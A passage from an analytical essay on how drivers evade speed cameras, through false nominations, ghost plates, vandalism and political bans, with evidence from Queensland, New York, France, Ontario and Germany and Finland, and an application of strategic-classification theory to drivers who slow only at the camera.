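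Nominations can also make penalties look more effective than they are. If a driver passes the next ticket to a relative, the driver appears in the records to have stopped speeding and the relative to have started. This could have inflated the fall of 4.6 percentage points in reoffending that Gauriot and Wisniewska found in the band with extra points. To avoid the problem, they took first offences only from fixed cameras, but they counted later offences from mobile cameras too. When they counted only later offences at fixed cameras, the fall was 2.8 percentage points and still significant.

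Transfers are too rare to explain much of that difference. Even if one extra repeat offence in every hundred had been transferred to someone else, the measured reoffending rate would have dropped by only about a third of a percentage point from its initial 34.8%. The figure is probably smaller because fixed cameras alone catch fewer repeat offenders. In the bands where only fines rose, the estimated fall was 0.9 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

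The reform seems to have deterred more drivers than it led to blame others. For every 100 drivers caught in the 11–12 km/h band, about five fewer were caught again within a year, while at most one more owner in every 100 named somebody else. But the owners closest to losing their licences have the most to gain from a false nomination, and letting them keep their licences defeats the purpose of counting points.

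In Finland, where fines depend on income, drivers have a different reason to pass on a ticket. Gauriot and Wisniewska point out that a high earner there could save money by letting a low earner take the blame.

### Why dangerous drivers may be the ones who disappear

Using a ghost plate has a more or less fixed cost, while its benefit grows with every offence. Suppose a driver would receive $n$ camera tickets a year at a fine of $F$ each, and that hiding the plate costs $C$ a year, including the risk of a penalty for the plate itself. Hiding it pays when

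$$nF > C.$$

If hiding a plate costs $400 a year, an invented figure, a driver facing New York's $50 fine breaks even at eight tickets a year. Someone who gets one ticket a year has no reason to hide the plate, but a driver who gets 20 saves $600. Doubling the fine to $100 would lower the break-even point to four tickets and give more drivers a reason to hide their plates. Drivers with hidden plates also aren't fined for further offences, so they may speed more than before.

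This would matter a lot for safety, given the crash record of New York's worst repeat offenders. It would also make the city's published violation figures misleadingly low, because a speeder who drops out of the record looks the same in them as one who has slowed down.

The campaign group Transportation Alternatives tracked the ten worst speeders in New York's camera records. Three of them suddenly stopped receiving tickets, including one who had run up nearly $20,000 in speeding tickets. Streetsblog considers it much more likely that they removed or defaced their plates than that they slowed down. That is a reasonable guess, but they could also have sold their cars, moved away or crashed. These ten drivers were chosen because they were extreme, so their records don't show how common plate tampering is.

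In the Lords debate, one speaker claimed, without giving a source, that uninsured drivers are five times as likely as others to have a collision, and that their collisions are nine times as likely to be serious. Police use ANPR cameras to find uninsured drivers, which gives these drivers a reason to avoid the cameras, but nobody in the debate showed how many of them use ghost plates.

Many drivers who hide their plates may not be especially dangerous, since careful drivers owe tolls, parking fees and emission charges too. A taxi driver who goes to an airport ten times a day has a strong reason to hide a plate and may never speed. But speed cameras can't read a hidden plate either, so even a careful driver loses a reason to stay careful.

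New York could test fairly cheaply whether dangerous drivers are more likely to hide their plates. Its cameras measure a car's speed before anyone tries to read the plate, so the city could compare the speeds of cars with readable and unreadable plates. If the cars with unreadable plates were much faster, that would suggest the theory is right. The city would need to keep the speed data for rejected events and separate missing plates from temporary ones and from plates that another vehicle had blocked.

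Ghost plates can also do harm after a crash, because police can't use witnesses or camera footage to trace a driver who flees. The New York City Council mentions reports of such drivers leaving crash scenes but gives no count. The College of Policing describes a Greater Manchester Police scheme to find vehicles with ghost plates. Some of the vehicles it found had been involved in road collisions, and others in armed robberies and burglaries. Without a comparison with ordinary vehicles, we can't tell whether drivers with ghost plates crashed more often or were just harder to find.

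### Radio tags and other remedies

A New York State Senate bill, S6158, would let the authorities identify a car without reading its plate. It would require the Department of Motor Vehicles to put an encrypted radio chip in every new registration sticker, and a roadside reader could identify the car from the chip's signal. According to the bill's text, drivers would find a chip harder to tamper with than a plate, and most lack the skills to defeat it electronically.

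The bill was still pending in March 2026. New York's legislature works in two-year sessions, so if the bill doesn't pass by the end of 2026, its sponsor will have to introduce it again.

This bill alone seems unlikely to end the arms race over speeding, although Streetsblog suggests it could. The chips would be only in vehicles registered in New York, while the Council's survey was about vehicles with out-of-state plates or none. Drivers could also remove the sticker, although police could easily pick out a car with neither a chip nor a valid plate. Radio tags would work best against cloned New York plates, because the chip and the plate would identify different vehicles. They would also let the state track law-abiding drivers wherever it installed readers, much as ANPR already does.

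Another approach is to impose stiffer penalties for evasion. In Britain, the penalty for a non-compliant plate is usually £100, though courts can impose up to £1,000. One speaker in the Lords complained that using a false plate was a better bet than paying for insurance. The parliamentary group wants higher fines, points for drivers who use illegal plates, and seizure of repeat offenders' vehicles. By September 2026, the Department for Transport had consulted on stronger penalties but had not announced any. A pending New York bill, S7905, would add points for drivers repeatedly convicted of obscuring their plates.

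Points make sense here because they hurt frequent offenders most, who have the strongest reason to hide their plates. But a higher penalty only works if police stop the car, because the owner can't be fined for the plate if the camera can't identify the vehicle. The new detectors are therefore more useful when officers are waiting down the road, as they were in Surrey. New York's plan to put speed limiters in repeat offenders' cars has the same weakness, because the city has to know which cars are theirs.

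Britain could also make false plates harder to buy. More than 34,000 businesses are registered to supply plates, many of them run from small workshops or private homes. The parliamentary group wants to reduce that number through annual fees, audits and criminal record checks, and to introduce a standard plate with security features. BNMA (2026) supports security features and a system for tracing a plate's components to their origin. These ideas may well be good, but the association represents plate manufacturers, who could profit from fewer small competitors and a more expensive product.

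Checking plates at the annual vehicle inspection would achieve less. The government told the Lords that inspectors already check them, and that many people with false plates keep a legal set for the test.

Radio tags and secure plates identify only the car, so they don't prevent false nominations. The obvious remedy is a clear photograph of the driver, which Queensland's fixed cameras already provide. Where a mobile camera can't take one, officials could check a random sample of nominations and look more closely at owners who are near suspension or who repeatedly name the same person. Queensland's transport department presumably holds the vehicle and owner records that Gauriot and Wisniewska lacked, so it could also check whether nominations rise as owners approach 12 points.

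## Destroying cameras and voting them out

A driver who hides a plate or names someone else as the offender escapes only their own penalties, which is why Gauriot and Wisniewska could count transfers one fine at a time. Destroying a camera, or persuading a government to ban it, lets everyone who drives past it escape penalties.

### France's broken cameras

France cut the speed limit on two-way rural roads without a central barrier from 90 to 80 km/h on 1 July 2018. According to The Independent's *Gilets jaunes protesters 'destroy over half of speed cameras' in France*, attacks on speed cameras began then and grew with the yellow-vest protests, which started that November over fuel taxes. By December, 250 of the country's 3,275 cameras were beyond repair and 1,500 no longer worked. Mediapart reported that the interior minister, Christophe Castaner, put the damage at almost 60% of the network.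 Ministers at one point estimated that about 80% of fixed cameras had been damaged, according to The Local's *Dozens of France's new 'invincible' speed cameras have already been vandalised* (2019).

Some cameras that protesters had covered could still measure speed. In December, violations at these cameras averaged four times the usual number, Castaner said in remarks quoted by Highways Magazine. This is the most direct evidence that drivers responded to the damage, but it covers only the roads beside cameras that were visibly out of action.

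Speeds changed much less across the rural network. The French Road Safety Observatory's *Provisional 12 months evaluation of the speed limit reduction* (2019) used 50 permanent sensors, which showed cars slowing by 3.9 km/h after the limit changed and then speeding up by about 1 km/h from November. The Observatory attributes that rise to the vandalism. But *Lowering the speed limit to 80 km/h* (2020), the final evaluation by the public agency Cerema, reports the same sharp drop and slight recovery when France tried the lower limit on three roads in 2015–17, before the yellow vest protests. After the nationwide change, speeds also stopped rising in mid-2019. Over the first 18 months they averaged 3.3 km/h below their June 2018 level, even though most fixed cameras were out of action for part of that time.

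The effect on deaths is less certain. Lichfield (2019), in *Why the yellow vests are accountable for over 100 deaths in France*, blamed the movement for more than 100 extra deaths compared with the year before. The Observatory's later figures show 1,297 deaths from November 2018 to March 2019, 51 more than a year earlier. The average for those months in 2013–17 was 1,295, so the increase reflects a below-average count the previous winter.

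February 2019 caused the most alarm, when road deaths rose by 17% and officials attributed the rise to the destruction of cameras. Rural roads had 143 deaths that month, close to the average of 144, and the excess was all in towns and on motorways. The Connexion points out that the month was exceptionally sunny, which may have brought out more cyclists. It also quotes the road safety researcher Laurent Carnis, who had no doubt that the destruction had done harm but said that measuring that harm meant accounting for everything else that affects crashes.

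The Observatory made two estimates of the lives that France failed to save by June 2019. The first estimate is 150, because the lower speed limit seemed to save 30 lives a month before November 2018 and only 11 a month afterwards. The second is 40, based on the rise in speeds. The first depends heavily on October 2018, when deaths were 61 below average. Without that month, the early saving falls to 19 lives a month and the estimate falls to about 60.

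These figures show only the order of events, so they can't prove that broken cameras caused more deaths. In the first half of 2019, deaths in towns and on motorways, where the limit hadn't changed, were 9% above average, as one would expect if broken cameras were to blame. Deaths there returned to normal in the second half, even though vandals were still attacking the new cameras in August.

Still, working cameras can't have been the only thing keeping deaths down. Blais and Carnis (2015) linked France's camera programme to a 19.7% fall in traffic deaths. Losing that whole benefit would have raised deaths by about a quarter, but slightly fewer people died in the first half of 2019 than in the first half of 2018. The lower speed limit will have offset some of the harm, and drivers could still meet police or a working camera. A better test would compare roads where cameras were destroyed with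 similar roads where they stayed intact, but nobody seems to have published one.

The protesters won a partial victory on the speed limit. A law of December 2019 let local authorities return to 90 km/h, and Haute-Marne was the first to do so, in January 2020. Meanwhile, public support for the lower limit rose from 30% shortly before it took effect to 43% in October 2019 and 48% in June 2020. The cameras also came back, and the interior ministry said in reply to Lelouis (2023), *Sur l'ampleur de dégradation des radars*, that by 2022 the damage had fallen to near its 2016 level.

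### Ontario's ban

An Ontario law took away municipalities' power to run speed cameras from 14 November 2025, which ended Toronto's programme of 150 cameras, most of them near schools.

Two reports had already linked Toronto's cameras to slower driving. SickKids' *Automated speed enforcement significantly reduces speeding in Toronto school zones* reports that mobile cameras cut the number of speeding vehicles by 45% across 250 school zones between 2020 and 2022. The City of Toronto's *Automated Speed Enforcement Program Evaluation* (2023) found that the 85th percentile speed (the speed that 15% of drivers exceed) fell by 7.4 km/h, and comparisons with control sites suggested that the cameras caused the drop. At 39 sites, some of the effect remained four to six weeks after the camera was moved.

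After the ban, Toronto measured speeds again at 104 former camera sites. The 85th percentile speed had risen by an average of 4.8 km/h, according to the city's *Supplemental Report on the Safety Impacts* (2026).

| Speed over the limit | Share of vehicles with cameras | Share after the ban |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 km/h | 18.4% | 35.7% |
| 11–15 km/h | 1.4% | 5.2% |
| 16 km/h or more | 0.6% | 2.9% |

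The headline of CP24's *Drivers speeding well above posted limit has surged nearly 400 per cent* (2026) comes from the last row, and it sounds more dramatic than a rise from 0.6% to 2.9%. But on streets with a 30 km/h limit, the share of drivers going at least 11 km/h over the limit rose from about 5% to 19%.

This is good evidence that removing the cameras caused the speeding. The province switched off every camera on the same day, regardless of conditions at each site, and speeds rose at 101 of the 104 sites. The city had no comparison sites this time. Its "before" figures came from the cameras and its "after" figures from three-day surveys, but staff checked the two methods against each other and found a difference of less than 1 km/h.

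The figures are weaker evidence about speeds on the rest of each street. If drivers had been slowing only near the camera, speeds there would jump after the ban while speeds 300 m away would hardly change. In a survey by the motoring association CAA, cited in York Region's *Data shows Automated Speed Enforcement making a difference on Regional roads*, 73% of Ontario drivers said they slowed down near a speed camera, but only 52% said they were unlikely to speed up again afterwards.

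Other cities report similar changes. *Ottawa speed cameras are gone, and now speeders are back* (Helmer, 2026) reports that compliance at former camera sites in Ottawa fell from 87% to 41% in three months. Brampton has kept its cameras running as speed sensors, so it can compare speeds from the same device with and without fines. Its early data show a significant rise in drivers going more than 11 km/h over the limit, according to *Feeling the need for speed* (The Pointer, 2026).

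The most extreme figure comes from Parkside Drive in Toronto, where vandals had repeatedly cut down the camera before the province banned it. *Speeding on this Toronto street up more than 500%* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the number of vehicles doing at least 60 km/h there rose by more than 500% in July 2026. Parkside Drive is unlikely to be typical, because it attracted so much speeding and vandalism.

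Toronto's traffic deaths don't yet show an effect from removing the cameras. The city had 25 fatal collisions in the six months from December 2025. In the same months of the previous four years, when it still had cameras, it had 25, 16, 21 and 17. CP24 left out the first of those years, which makes the latest figure look unprecedented. Only two of the latest 25 collisions happened within 100 m of a former camera. City staff say they need more time, and they don't yet have complete records of serious injuries.

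### Keeping the cameras but dropping the fines

Mexico City took a middle course in 2019. It stopped fining local drivers for most camera offences in January, and in June it introduced penalty points that led to compulsory courses and community service. Quintero Valverde, Perez-Ferrer and colleagues (2022) found in *Evaluation of road safety policies and their enforcement in Mexico City, 2015–2019* that road deaths had been falling by 0.4% a week before June and rose by 2.3% a week afterwards. The trend in injury collisions also turned upwards.

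They conclude that dropping the fines was harmful, but they model the change as starting in June, so the "before" period includes five months without fines. The "after" period is under seven months, and the analysis of the 2019 change had no comparison group. The death rate also fell from 6.7 per 100,000 people in 2016–18 to 4.1 in 2019 as a whole. This evidence is much weaker than the evidence from Toronto.

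### Why people turn against cameras

The most common complaint is that cameras exist to raise money. Many rural protesters in France saw the 80 km/h limit as an extra tax, and some said the cameras took money from the poor. Ontario's premier, Doug Ford, called them a "cash grab". Toronto's mayor, Olivia Chow, replied that the fines had paid for school crossing guards. That is a decent use of the money, but it also meant the city relied on people speeding to fund the guards.

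Cameras also give drivers no chance to explain themselves. Criminologists use the term procedural justice for the idea that people accept a penalty more readily when the authority listens to them, treats everyone alike, shows respect and has trustworthy motives. But a 2008 British study by Wells found that drivers thought speed cameras unfair partly because they treated everyone alike, whatever the circumstances.

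Truelove, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Camera or cop*, asked 292 drivers to imagine a fine for using a phone, once from a police officer and once from a camera. On a five-point scale, drivers gave the officer 4.12 for fairness and the camera 3.87. They were more confident that the officer would decide correctly (3.92 against 3.63), and they expected the officer to listen more and be more respectful and polite. Their expectation of a chance to give their views and their trust in the motives behind the fine did not differ significantly between the two.

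These gaps are small, and the drivers rated cameras as reasonably fair. Only three of them had received a camera fine for phone use, so nearly everyone was guessing. The researchers recruited them through social media and a university, and may have missed the people angriest about cameras. The result on motives is a bit surprising if drivers think cameras are there to make money, though the survey may not have captured that suspicion.

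Truelove and colleagues also interviewed 26 Queensland police officers, several of whom worried about mistakes. One had seen drivers challenge camera fines because the object in their hand may not have been a phone. Another pointed out that when a camera catches a driver, nobody is there to ask whether there was an emergency. The vehicle's owner can contest the fine in court, but only after it has arrived.

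The best evidence that fairness matters comes from a Queensland experiment described by Truelove and colleagues. Some drivers caught by speed cameras received a letter written to sound fairer, using procedural-justice principles. Among those over 25, recipients were 11% less likely than the control group to commit another speeding offence in the next year. This result doesn't show whether such a letter would also make people less likely to vote against cameras or destroy them.

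### When stricter enforcement backfires

Stricter enforcement usually improves compliance, but it may also make people more likely to get rid of the cameras. Suppose a programme prevents $b$ deaths a year, and the chance that opponents end it in any given year is $q$. If it never comes back, it will last $1/q$ years on average and prevent

$$\frac{b}{q}$$

deaths in all. A mild programme that prevents 10 deaths a year and has a 2% chance of ending each year would prevent 500. A stricter one that prevents 15 a year but has a 5% chance of ending would prevent only 300. (These figures are invented.) Stricter enforcement is worth it in the long run only if it raises $b$ by a larger proportion than $q$.

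There is good evidence that speeding returns once cameras are removed, but much weaker evidence that strictness provokes their removal. The attacks on French cameras followed a lower speed limit, but they peaked during a revolt over fuel prices and taxes. Toronto doubled its cameras from 75 to 150 in early 2025 and lost them all that November, but the ban covered the whole province, including places that had not doubled theirs. New York greatly expanded its programme, yet the state renewed it in 2025, perhaps partly because the fine is a flat $50.

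A government can remove cameras even when most people don't oppose them. Houston's voters rejected their red-light cameras, but Ontario banned its speed cameras without a referendum. In December 2025, 49% of Ontarians called the ban the wrong move and 38% the right one, according to Angus Reid Institute's *Need for speed?* (2025). Supporters of Ford's party backed the ban. In the CAA survey, published a few months earlier, 73% of drivers supported cameras in targeted areas such as school zones, though that support may not extend to cameras elsewhere.

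### Objecting to cameras and evading them

Drivers' views on cameras don't always match how they drive. In the CAA survey, 40% of drivers admitted to speeding in the past year and 73% supported cameras in targeted areas, so at least 13% must have done both. Presumably, some careful drivers dislike automated fines.

Voters are entitled to decide that fairness or privacy matters more to them than some reduction in crashes, so voting against cameras isn't gaming. Destroying a camera, by contrast, wipes out the record of everyone's speed without making anyone drive better, and it overrides neighbours who wanted the camera there.

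Some attacks on cameras have nothing to do with dangerous driving. In London, opponents of the Ultra Low Emission Zone (ULEZ) damaged and stole its cameras around the time the zone expanded to the outer boroughs in August 2023. These cameras identify vehicles that owe an emissions charge, so disabling one reduces the city's revenue and may worsen air quality, but it doesn't affect speed enforcement. One reasonable objection to the charge is that it falls hardest on people who can't afford a newer car. A driver who cuts a cable to avoid paying may also believe this, so it is hard to tell whether an attack is a protest or an attempt to avoid the charge.

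One test of a principled objection to cameras is whether the objector supports another way to slow traffic. Ontario's government passes this test, at least on paper. It has committed C$210 million to traffic calming, and its transport minister, Prabmeet Sarkaria, argues that a speed bump works "one hundred per cent of the time". Bumps need no number plates or fines, so nobody can accuse the government of using them to raise revenue. But drivers can speed up between bumps much as they do between cameras. The city's 2023 evaluation also found the highest speeds mainly around suburban schools, many near fast arterial roads, where bumps would be hard to install without delaying buses and ambulances.

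## Strategic classification: modelling people who respond to a rule

A government that keeps its cameras must choose rules knowing that drivers will look for the easiest way to satisfy them. Strategic classification, a branch of machine-learning theory, studies the general problem of people who know how a rule works and change what it measures to get a better result. The theory shows when a stricter rule can offset the effect of gaming, and why stricter rules have so little effect on drivers who slow down only at the camera.

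### The basic model

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children whose parents own many books tend to do well at school. A school could therefore use the number of books at home to choose its pupils, but parents who knew this could fill an attic with unread books.

The model is a game in which the designer moves first and publishes a rule $f$, which accepts some people and rejects others. A person with features $x$ (here, the number of books) can then change them to $x'$ at a cost $c(x,x')$. If acceptance is worth 1 and rejection 0, the person chooses the $x'$ that maximises

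$$f(x') - c(x,x').$$

This choice is the person's best response. Someone the rule already accepts changes nothing. Anyone else finds the lowest-cost change that leads to acceptance, and makes it if its cost is less than 1. The designer anticipates these responses and chooses $f$ so that as many decisions as possible are correct for people's original features.

The model assumes that everyone knows the rule, that the designer knows how much money or effort each change takes, and that buying books has no effect on how well a child will do. Hardt and colleagues let people see the rule because information leaks and outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions.

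### Raising the threshold, and who pays for it

Suppose the school wants families that already own at least 100 books. Books cost $5 each and a place is worth $200, so a family will buy up to 39 books to get in. (With 40 it would only break even, and in the model it then buys none.) If the school sets the threshold at 100, every family with 61 or more books gets in. If it sets the threshold at 139, a family with 100 books buys 39 more and gets in, while a family with 99 would need 40 and gives up. The higher threshold therefore admits exactly the families the school wanted, although many of them game the rule by buying books to qualify.

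This works because families that start further from the threshold have to pay more to reach it. Hardt and colleagues proved a general version for what they call separable costs, where the cost of a change is a value for the end point minus a value for the starting point, or zero if the result is negative. The best rule is always a threshold on the end point's value, and a designer can quickly find a nearly optimal one from a sample of past cases. In a test on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, this method beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed only a little and the researchers' assumptions about costs were somewhat wrong.

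When costs are not separable, finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large problem. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a standard assumption, even finding a rule that no small change would improve can take impractically long. This difficulty matters little for a camera that reads a single number.

The school's threshold of 139 imposes a cost on families. A family with 100 books spends $195 on books it doesn't want, to get the place it would have got if nobody had gamed the rule. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define social burden as the average cost that deserving people must pay to be accepted. They proved that, for a broad class of costs, a designer who becomes more accurate by anticipating gaming always increases this burden.

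The burden can also fall unequally. If some families have to pay $10 a book, they will buy at most 19, so those with 100 to 119 books miss out even though the school wanted them. Milli and colleagues found a similar problem in 301,536 American credit scores. Among borrowers who repaid their loans, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. If raising a score by a point is equally hard for everyone, a lender that raises its threshold to guard against gaming therefore widens the gap in burden between the two groups. Milli and colleagues recommend that designers often choose a threshold between the one that ignores gaming and the one that is most accurate.

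### A driver with two speeds

A camera's rule is much like the school's, in that drivers whose measured speed is below a threshold pass and the others pay a fine. But a driver's speed at the camera can differ from their speed elsewhere, and the camera measures only the speed at the camera.

Take a 5 km road with a 50 km/h limit and one camera, for which drivers need to slow over 200 m. A careful driver likes to do 50 and a fast driver likes to do 70. Let $s_c$ be the speed at the camera and $s_e$ the speed elsewhere. If risk is the same all along the road and each extra km/h adds 3% to it, as in the World Health Organization's estimate for injury crashes, the risk compared with driving at 50 throughout is

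$$R = 0.04 \times 1.03^{\,s_c-50} + 0.96 \times 1.03^{\,s_e-50}.$$

The weights are the shares of the road near the camera and away from it. (A difference of 20 km/h probably stretches the estimate, but the comparison doesn't depend on the exact figure.)

| Driver | Speed at camera | Speed elsewhere | Time lost | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 50 | 50 | None | 1.00 |
| Fast, ignores the camera | 70 | 70 | None | 1.81 |
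| Fast, slows at the camera | 50 | 70 | 4 seconds | 1.77 |
| Fast, slows everywhere | 50 | 50 | 103 seconds | 1.00 |

Before the camera is installed, speed at that spot predicts a driver's risk very well. Afterwards, both drivers pass it at 50, although the fast driver still has 77% more risk than the other. Slowing only at the camera reduces the fast driver's risk by 2%, while slowing everywhere would reduce it by 45%. If the driver's time is worth $18 an hour, slowing at the camera costs 2 cents and slowing everywhere costs 51 cents. Both cost much less than a $50 fine, so the driver chooses the cheaper option and slows only at the camera.

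The school's remedy would be a stricter threshold, such as a fine for anyone above 40 km/h. The fast driver then slows to 40 for 200 m, at a cost of 4 cents, and goes back to 70. The careful driver also has to slow down, at a cost of 2 cents. The camera now records both at 40, but the fast driver's risk has fallen only from 1.77 to 1.76.

A stricter threshold fails here because it costs the two drivers almost the same. Let $d$ be the 200 m around the camera, $u$ the threshold, $v$ the fast driver's preferred speed and $w$ the careful driver's. The extra time that the fast driver loses by complying is

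$$d\left(\frac{1}{u}-\frac{1}{v}\right)-d\left(\frac{1}{u}-\frac{1}{w}\right)=d\left(\frac{1}{w}-\frac{1}{v}\right).$$

The threshold $u$ cancels out, so for any threshold of 50 km/h or below, the two drivers' compliance costs differ by 4 seconds, or 2 cents. To separate the drivers, compliance would have to cost the fast driver just over $50 and the careful driver just under $50. This requires a threshold of about 0.07 km/h, at which both drivers would take nearly three hours to pass the camera.

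Measuring average speed over the whole 5 km helps. A driver who slows only at the camera still averages 69 km/h. Lowering that average to 50 km/h takes the full 103 seconds, wherever the driver slows down. That time is worth 51 cents, still far less than the fine, so the same driver with the same preferences now complies along the whole road.

The example understates the benefit of ordinary cameras, because authorities place them where crashes are common. If a quarter of the road's risk were in the 200 m around the camera, slowing there would remove about 11% of the fast driver's risk instead of 2%.

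### Which kinds of effort a rule can encourage

In the school example, every change people made was a waste. But many rules, such as speed limits, exist to change behaviour. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask which changes a rule can bring about when the designer can see only the features that result from what people do.

In their model, a person divides a fixed amount of effort among several actions. If $x_j$ is the effort spent on action $j$, the value of feature $i$ is

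$$F_i = f_i\Big(\sum_j \alpha_{ji}x_j\Big),$$

where $\alpha_{ji}$ is how much a unit of that effort contributes to the feature, and $f_i$ is an increasing function with diminishing returns. The designer may use any rule under which better features never lead to a worse result.

One of their examples is a teacher who grades a test and some homework. A student can study, cheat on the test or copy the homework. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to both scores, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test alone, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework alone. Cheating and copying are each the quickest way to raise one score, but matching an hour of studying on both scores takes 40 minutes of each, or 80 minutes in total. The teacher can therefore get the student to spend all the time studying by choosing the right weights for the test and the homework.

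If cheating and copying each added 5 an hour, 48 minutes of the two combined would replace an hour of studying, and no grading scheme could get the student to study. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this test works in general. A rule can induce an action only if no mix of other actions produces features at least as good with less effort. If any rule can induce the action, a simple weighted sum of the features can too.

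The two-speed driver fits this model well if effort means time lost. Losing one second over the 200 m near the camera lowers the reading as much as losing 25 seconds spread over the whole 5 km, so the driver can slow at the camera instead of everywhere. Higher fines, steeper fines and lower thresholds can't change this ratio, because they all depend on the same reading.

With more cameras, drivers who slow only at the cameras lose more time. With two known cameras, they lose 8% of the time they would lose by slowing everywhere. The figure reaches 100% only with 25 cameras, enough to cover the entire road. In practice, fewer should be enough to make drivers slow everywhere, because braking and speeding up again is a nuisance. If each slowdown bothers the driver as much as losing another 10 seconds, holding a steady 50 becomes the easier choice at eight cameras.

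### Gaming, improvement and causes

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define the difference between gaming and improvement in terms of cause and effect. Let $Y$ be the outcome the designer cares about, such as a driver's safety, and let $Y_f$ be the outcome after people have responded to the rule $f$. The improvement is

$$I(f)=\mathbb{E}[Y_f]-\mathbb{E}[Y].$$

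If this average change is positive, the rule encourages improvement. Otherwise it encourages gaming.

The paper's main example is an employer who favours programmers with many contributions to open-source software. If contributing makes people better programmers, the rule will improve the applicants. If good programmers just happen to contribute more, the rule will produce more contributions but no more skill. The employer's records could look the same in both cases, because skilled applicants contribute more either way.

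Before a camera goes up, people who drive fast at that spot also drive fast elsewhere, because they like driving fast. Their speed at the spot affects the risk there, but it doesn't cause their speed on the rest of the road. An authority that looked only at speed records from before the camera might expect it to make drivers safer everywhere. To find out whether it does, the authority has to install one and see whether drivers also slow down elsewhere.

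Miller and colleagues proved that designing rules that encourage improvement is at least as hard as working out which features cause the outcome, because any method that reliably produced such rules could also be used to discover those causes. The proof holds even if people respond only approximately as well as they could.

A rule can improve an outcome even when it measures something that doesn't cause that outcome. Miller and colleagues show that this happens when people find it easier to change the cause along with the measured feature than to change the measured feature alone. Similarly, a driver might hold a steady 50 because braking for eight cameras is tiresome.

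This definition of improvement is a bit lenient for judging cameras, because any positive change counts, even the 2% reduction in risk when the fast driver slows for 200 m. It is more informative to compare the actual improvement with the improvement implied by the camera reading. A drop from 70 to 50 along the whole road would reduce risk by 45%, so nearly all of the apparent gain does not occur.

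Houston's red-light cameras fare worse under the definition. They count as encouraging gaming because total crashes hardly changed. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the word "gaming" usually implies a moral judgement from the point of view of whoever runs the system.

### Whether drivers find the best response

Penalties that rise in steps are a good test of whether people respond as exactly as the basic model assumes. If the fine jumps at 30 km/h over the limit, a driver who would otherwise do 31 over should slow down slightly to avoid the higher fine. Researchers should then see a cluster of drivers just below the step, known as bunching, and a gap just above it.

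Traxler, Westermaier and Wohlschlegel (2017), in *Bunching on the Autobahn?*, looked for this pattern in Germany. They used 154,970 speeding tickets from stretches of motorway with a limit of 100 km/h, and about 290,000 readings from single-lane roads where the sensors were not used for enforcement. They estimated how many drivers would have driven at each speed without the steps, and compared this with the actual number.

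| Step (km/h over the limit) | Road | Extra drivers at or just below the step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Single-lane | 5%, not significant |
| 15 | Single-lane | 17% |
| 20 | Motorway | Positive but imprecise |
| 25 | Motorway | 36% |
| 30 | Motorway | 42% |
| 40, 50 and 60 | Motorway | None |

These percentages make the effect sound larger than it is, because they compare the extra drivers with the number expected at a single km/h. At the 25 km/h step, the extra drivers were about one in 1,500 of all drivers who passed, a rough figure calculated from the shares of drivers above each step. There was also no gap above any of the steps.

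Ignorance of the steps isn't the main reason. When Traxler and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 German drivers, roughly half correctly identified each step they were asked about. Of those who admitted speeding on motorways, 85% said they would stay just below a step. But this is difficult, because a speedometer may legally show up to 13% more than the true speed, and the police subtract 3% from the measured speed before setting the penalty. Nearly all the drivers knew about this deduction, but only about a third of those knew its size.

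Drivers also gain little from slowing just enough to avoid a higher fine. After a 2009 reform, the fine rose by €40 for drivers more than 30 km/h over the limit. If a driver has a one-in-1,000 chance of meeting a camera on a trip, slowing from 31 to 30 km/h over the limit saves 4 cents on average. By contrast, a driver who ignores a visible camera in the two-speed example pays $50 to save 2 cents' worth of time. It makes sense that drivers respond strongly to cameras they can see and only weakly to steps in the penalty.

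Drivers bunched at 25 km/h over the limit even though the fine rises by only €10 there. They may have been avoiding the extra penalty points that also start at that step. This would fit the evidence from Queensland, where extra points seemed to deter drivers more than higher fines did.

The 2009 reform raised fines for anyone more than 20 km/h over the limit. The share of passing cars above that speed then fell from 3.0% to 2.3%, but Traxler and colleagues had no comparison group and advise caution in attributing the fall to the higher fines. Their survey gives another reason for doubt, since drivers' estimates of the fines in 2013 were still closer to the old amounts.

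### Learning from a fine

Finnish drivers don't seem to respond to penalty steps. Their speeding fines depend on income once they are more than 20 km/h over the limit, and there is no maximum. The ice hockey player Rasmus Ristolainen had to pay about €120,000 in 2019. *How Do People React to Income-Based Fines?* (Kaila, 2026) linked camera tickets to tax records and found no sign of speeds bunching just below this step, even among the quarter of drivers with the highest incomes, whose fines rose by about €500 on average at that point.

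Drivers who get tickets are not typical, so Kaila also checked traffic sensors that record every passing car and found no bunching there either. At one site with both a sensor and a police camera, speeds peaked sharply at the limit but showed nothing unusual at the step. Drivers there apparently aimed for the posted limit instead of working out which speed would suit them best.

Drivers did respond after being fined. Kaila compared drivers caught just below the speed at which fines jump with drivers caught just above it, who paid about €200 more on average. Over the next six months, the drivers with the larger fines were about 15% less likely to commit another traffic offence. The effect came mainly from high earners and was no longer statistically significant after a year. If these drivers had already known how large the fine would be, they should have learned nothing from its size. Kaila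 suggests that drivers assume fines rise smoothly with speed, and revise that belief when a fine is larger than they expected.

*Learning from Law Enforcement* (Dušek and Traxler, 2019) uses the driving histories of more than one million cars in a suburb of Prague to study the same kind of learning. According to Kaila, the paper shows that getting a ticket reduces reoffending, but a higher fine reduces it no more than a lower one. This may be compatible with the Finnish result, because the poorest quarter of drivers in Finland, whose fines rose by only about €50, didn't respond to the increase either.

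Kaila estimates that a flat €215 increase in the fine at the step would prevent as much reoffending as Finland's income-based increase. But the poorest quarter of drivers would face an increase of €215 instead of €52, while the increase for the richest would fall by more than half.

The German and Finnish results are a problem for any policy that depends on drivers knowing exactly where a penalty changes. They matter much less for the two-speed example, because to slow down for 200 m a driver needs only to notice a yellow box and know roughly what it does.

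### Drivers who know only part of the rule

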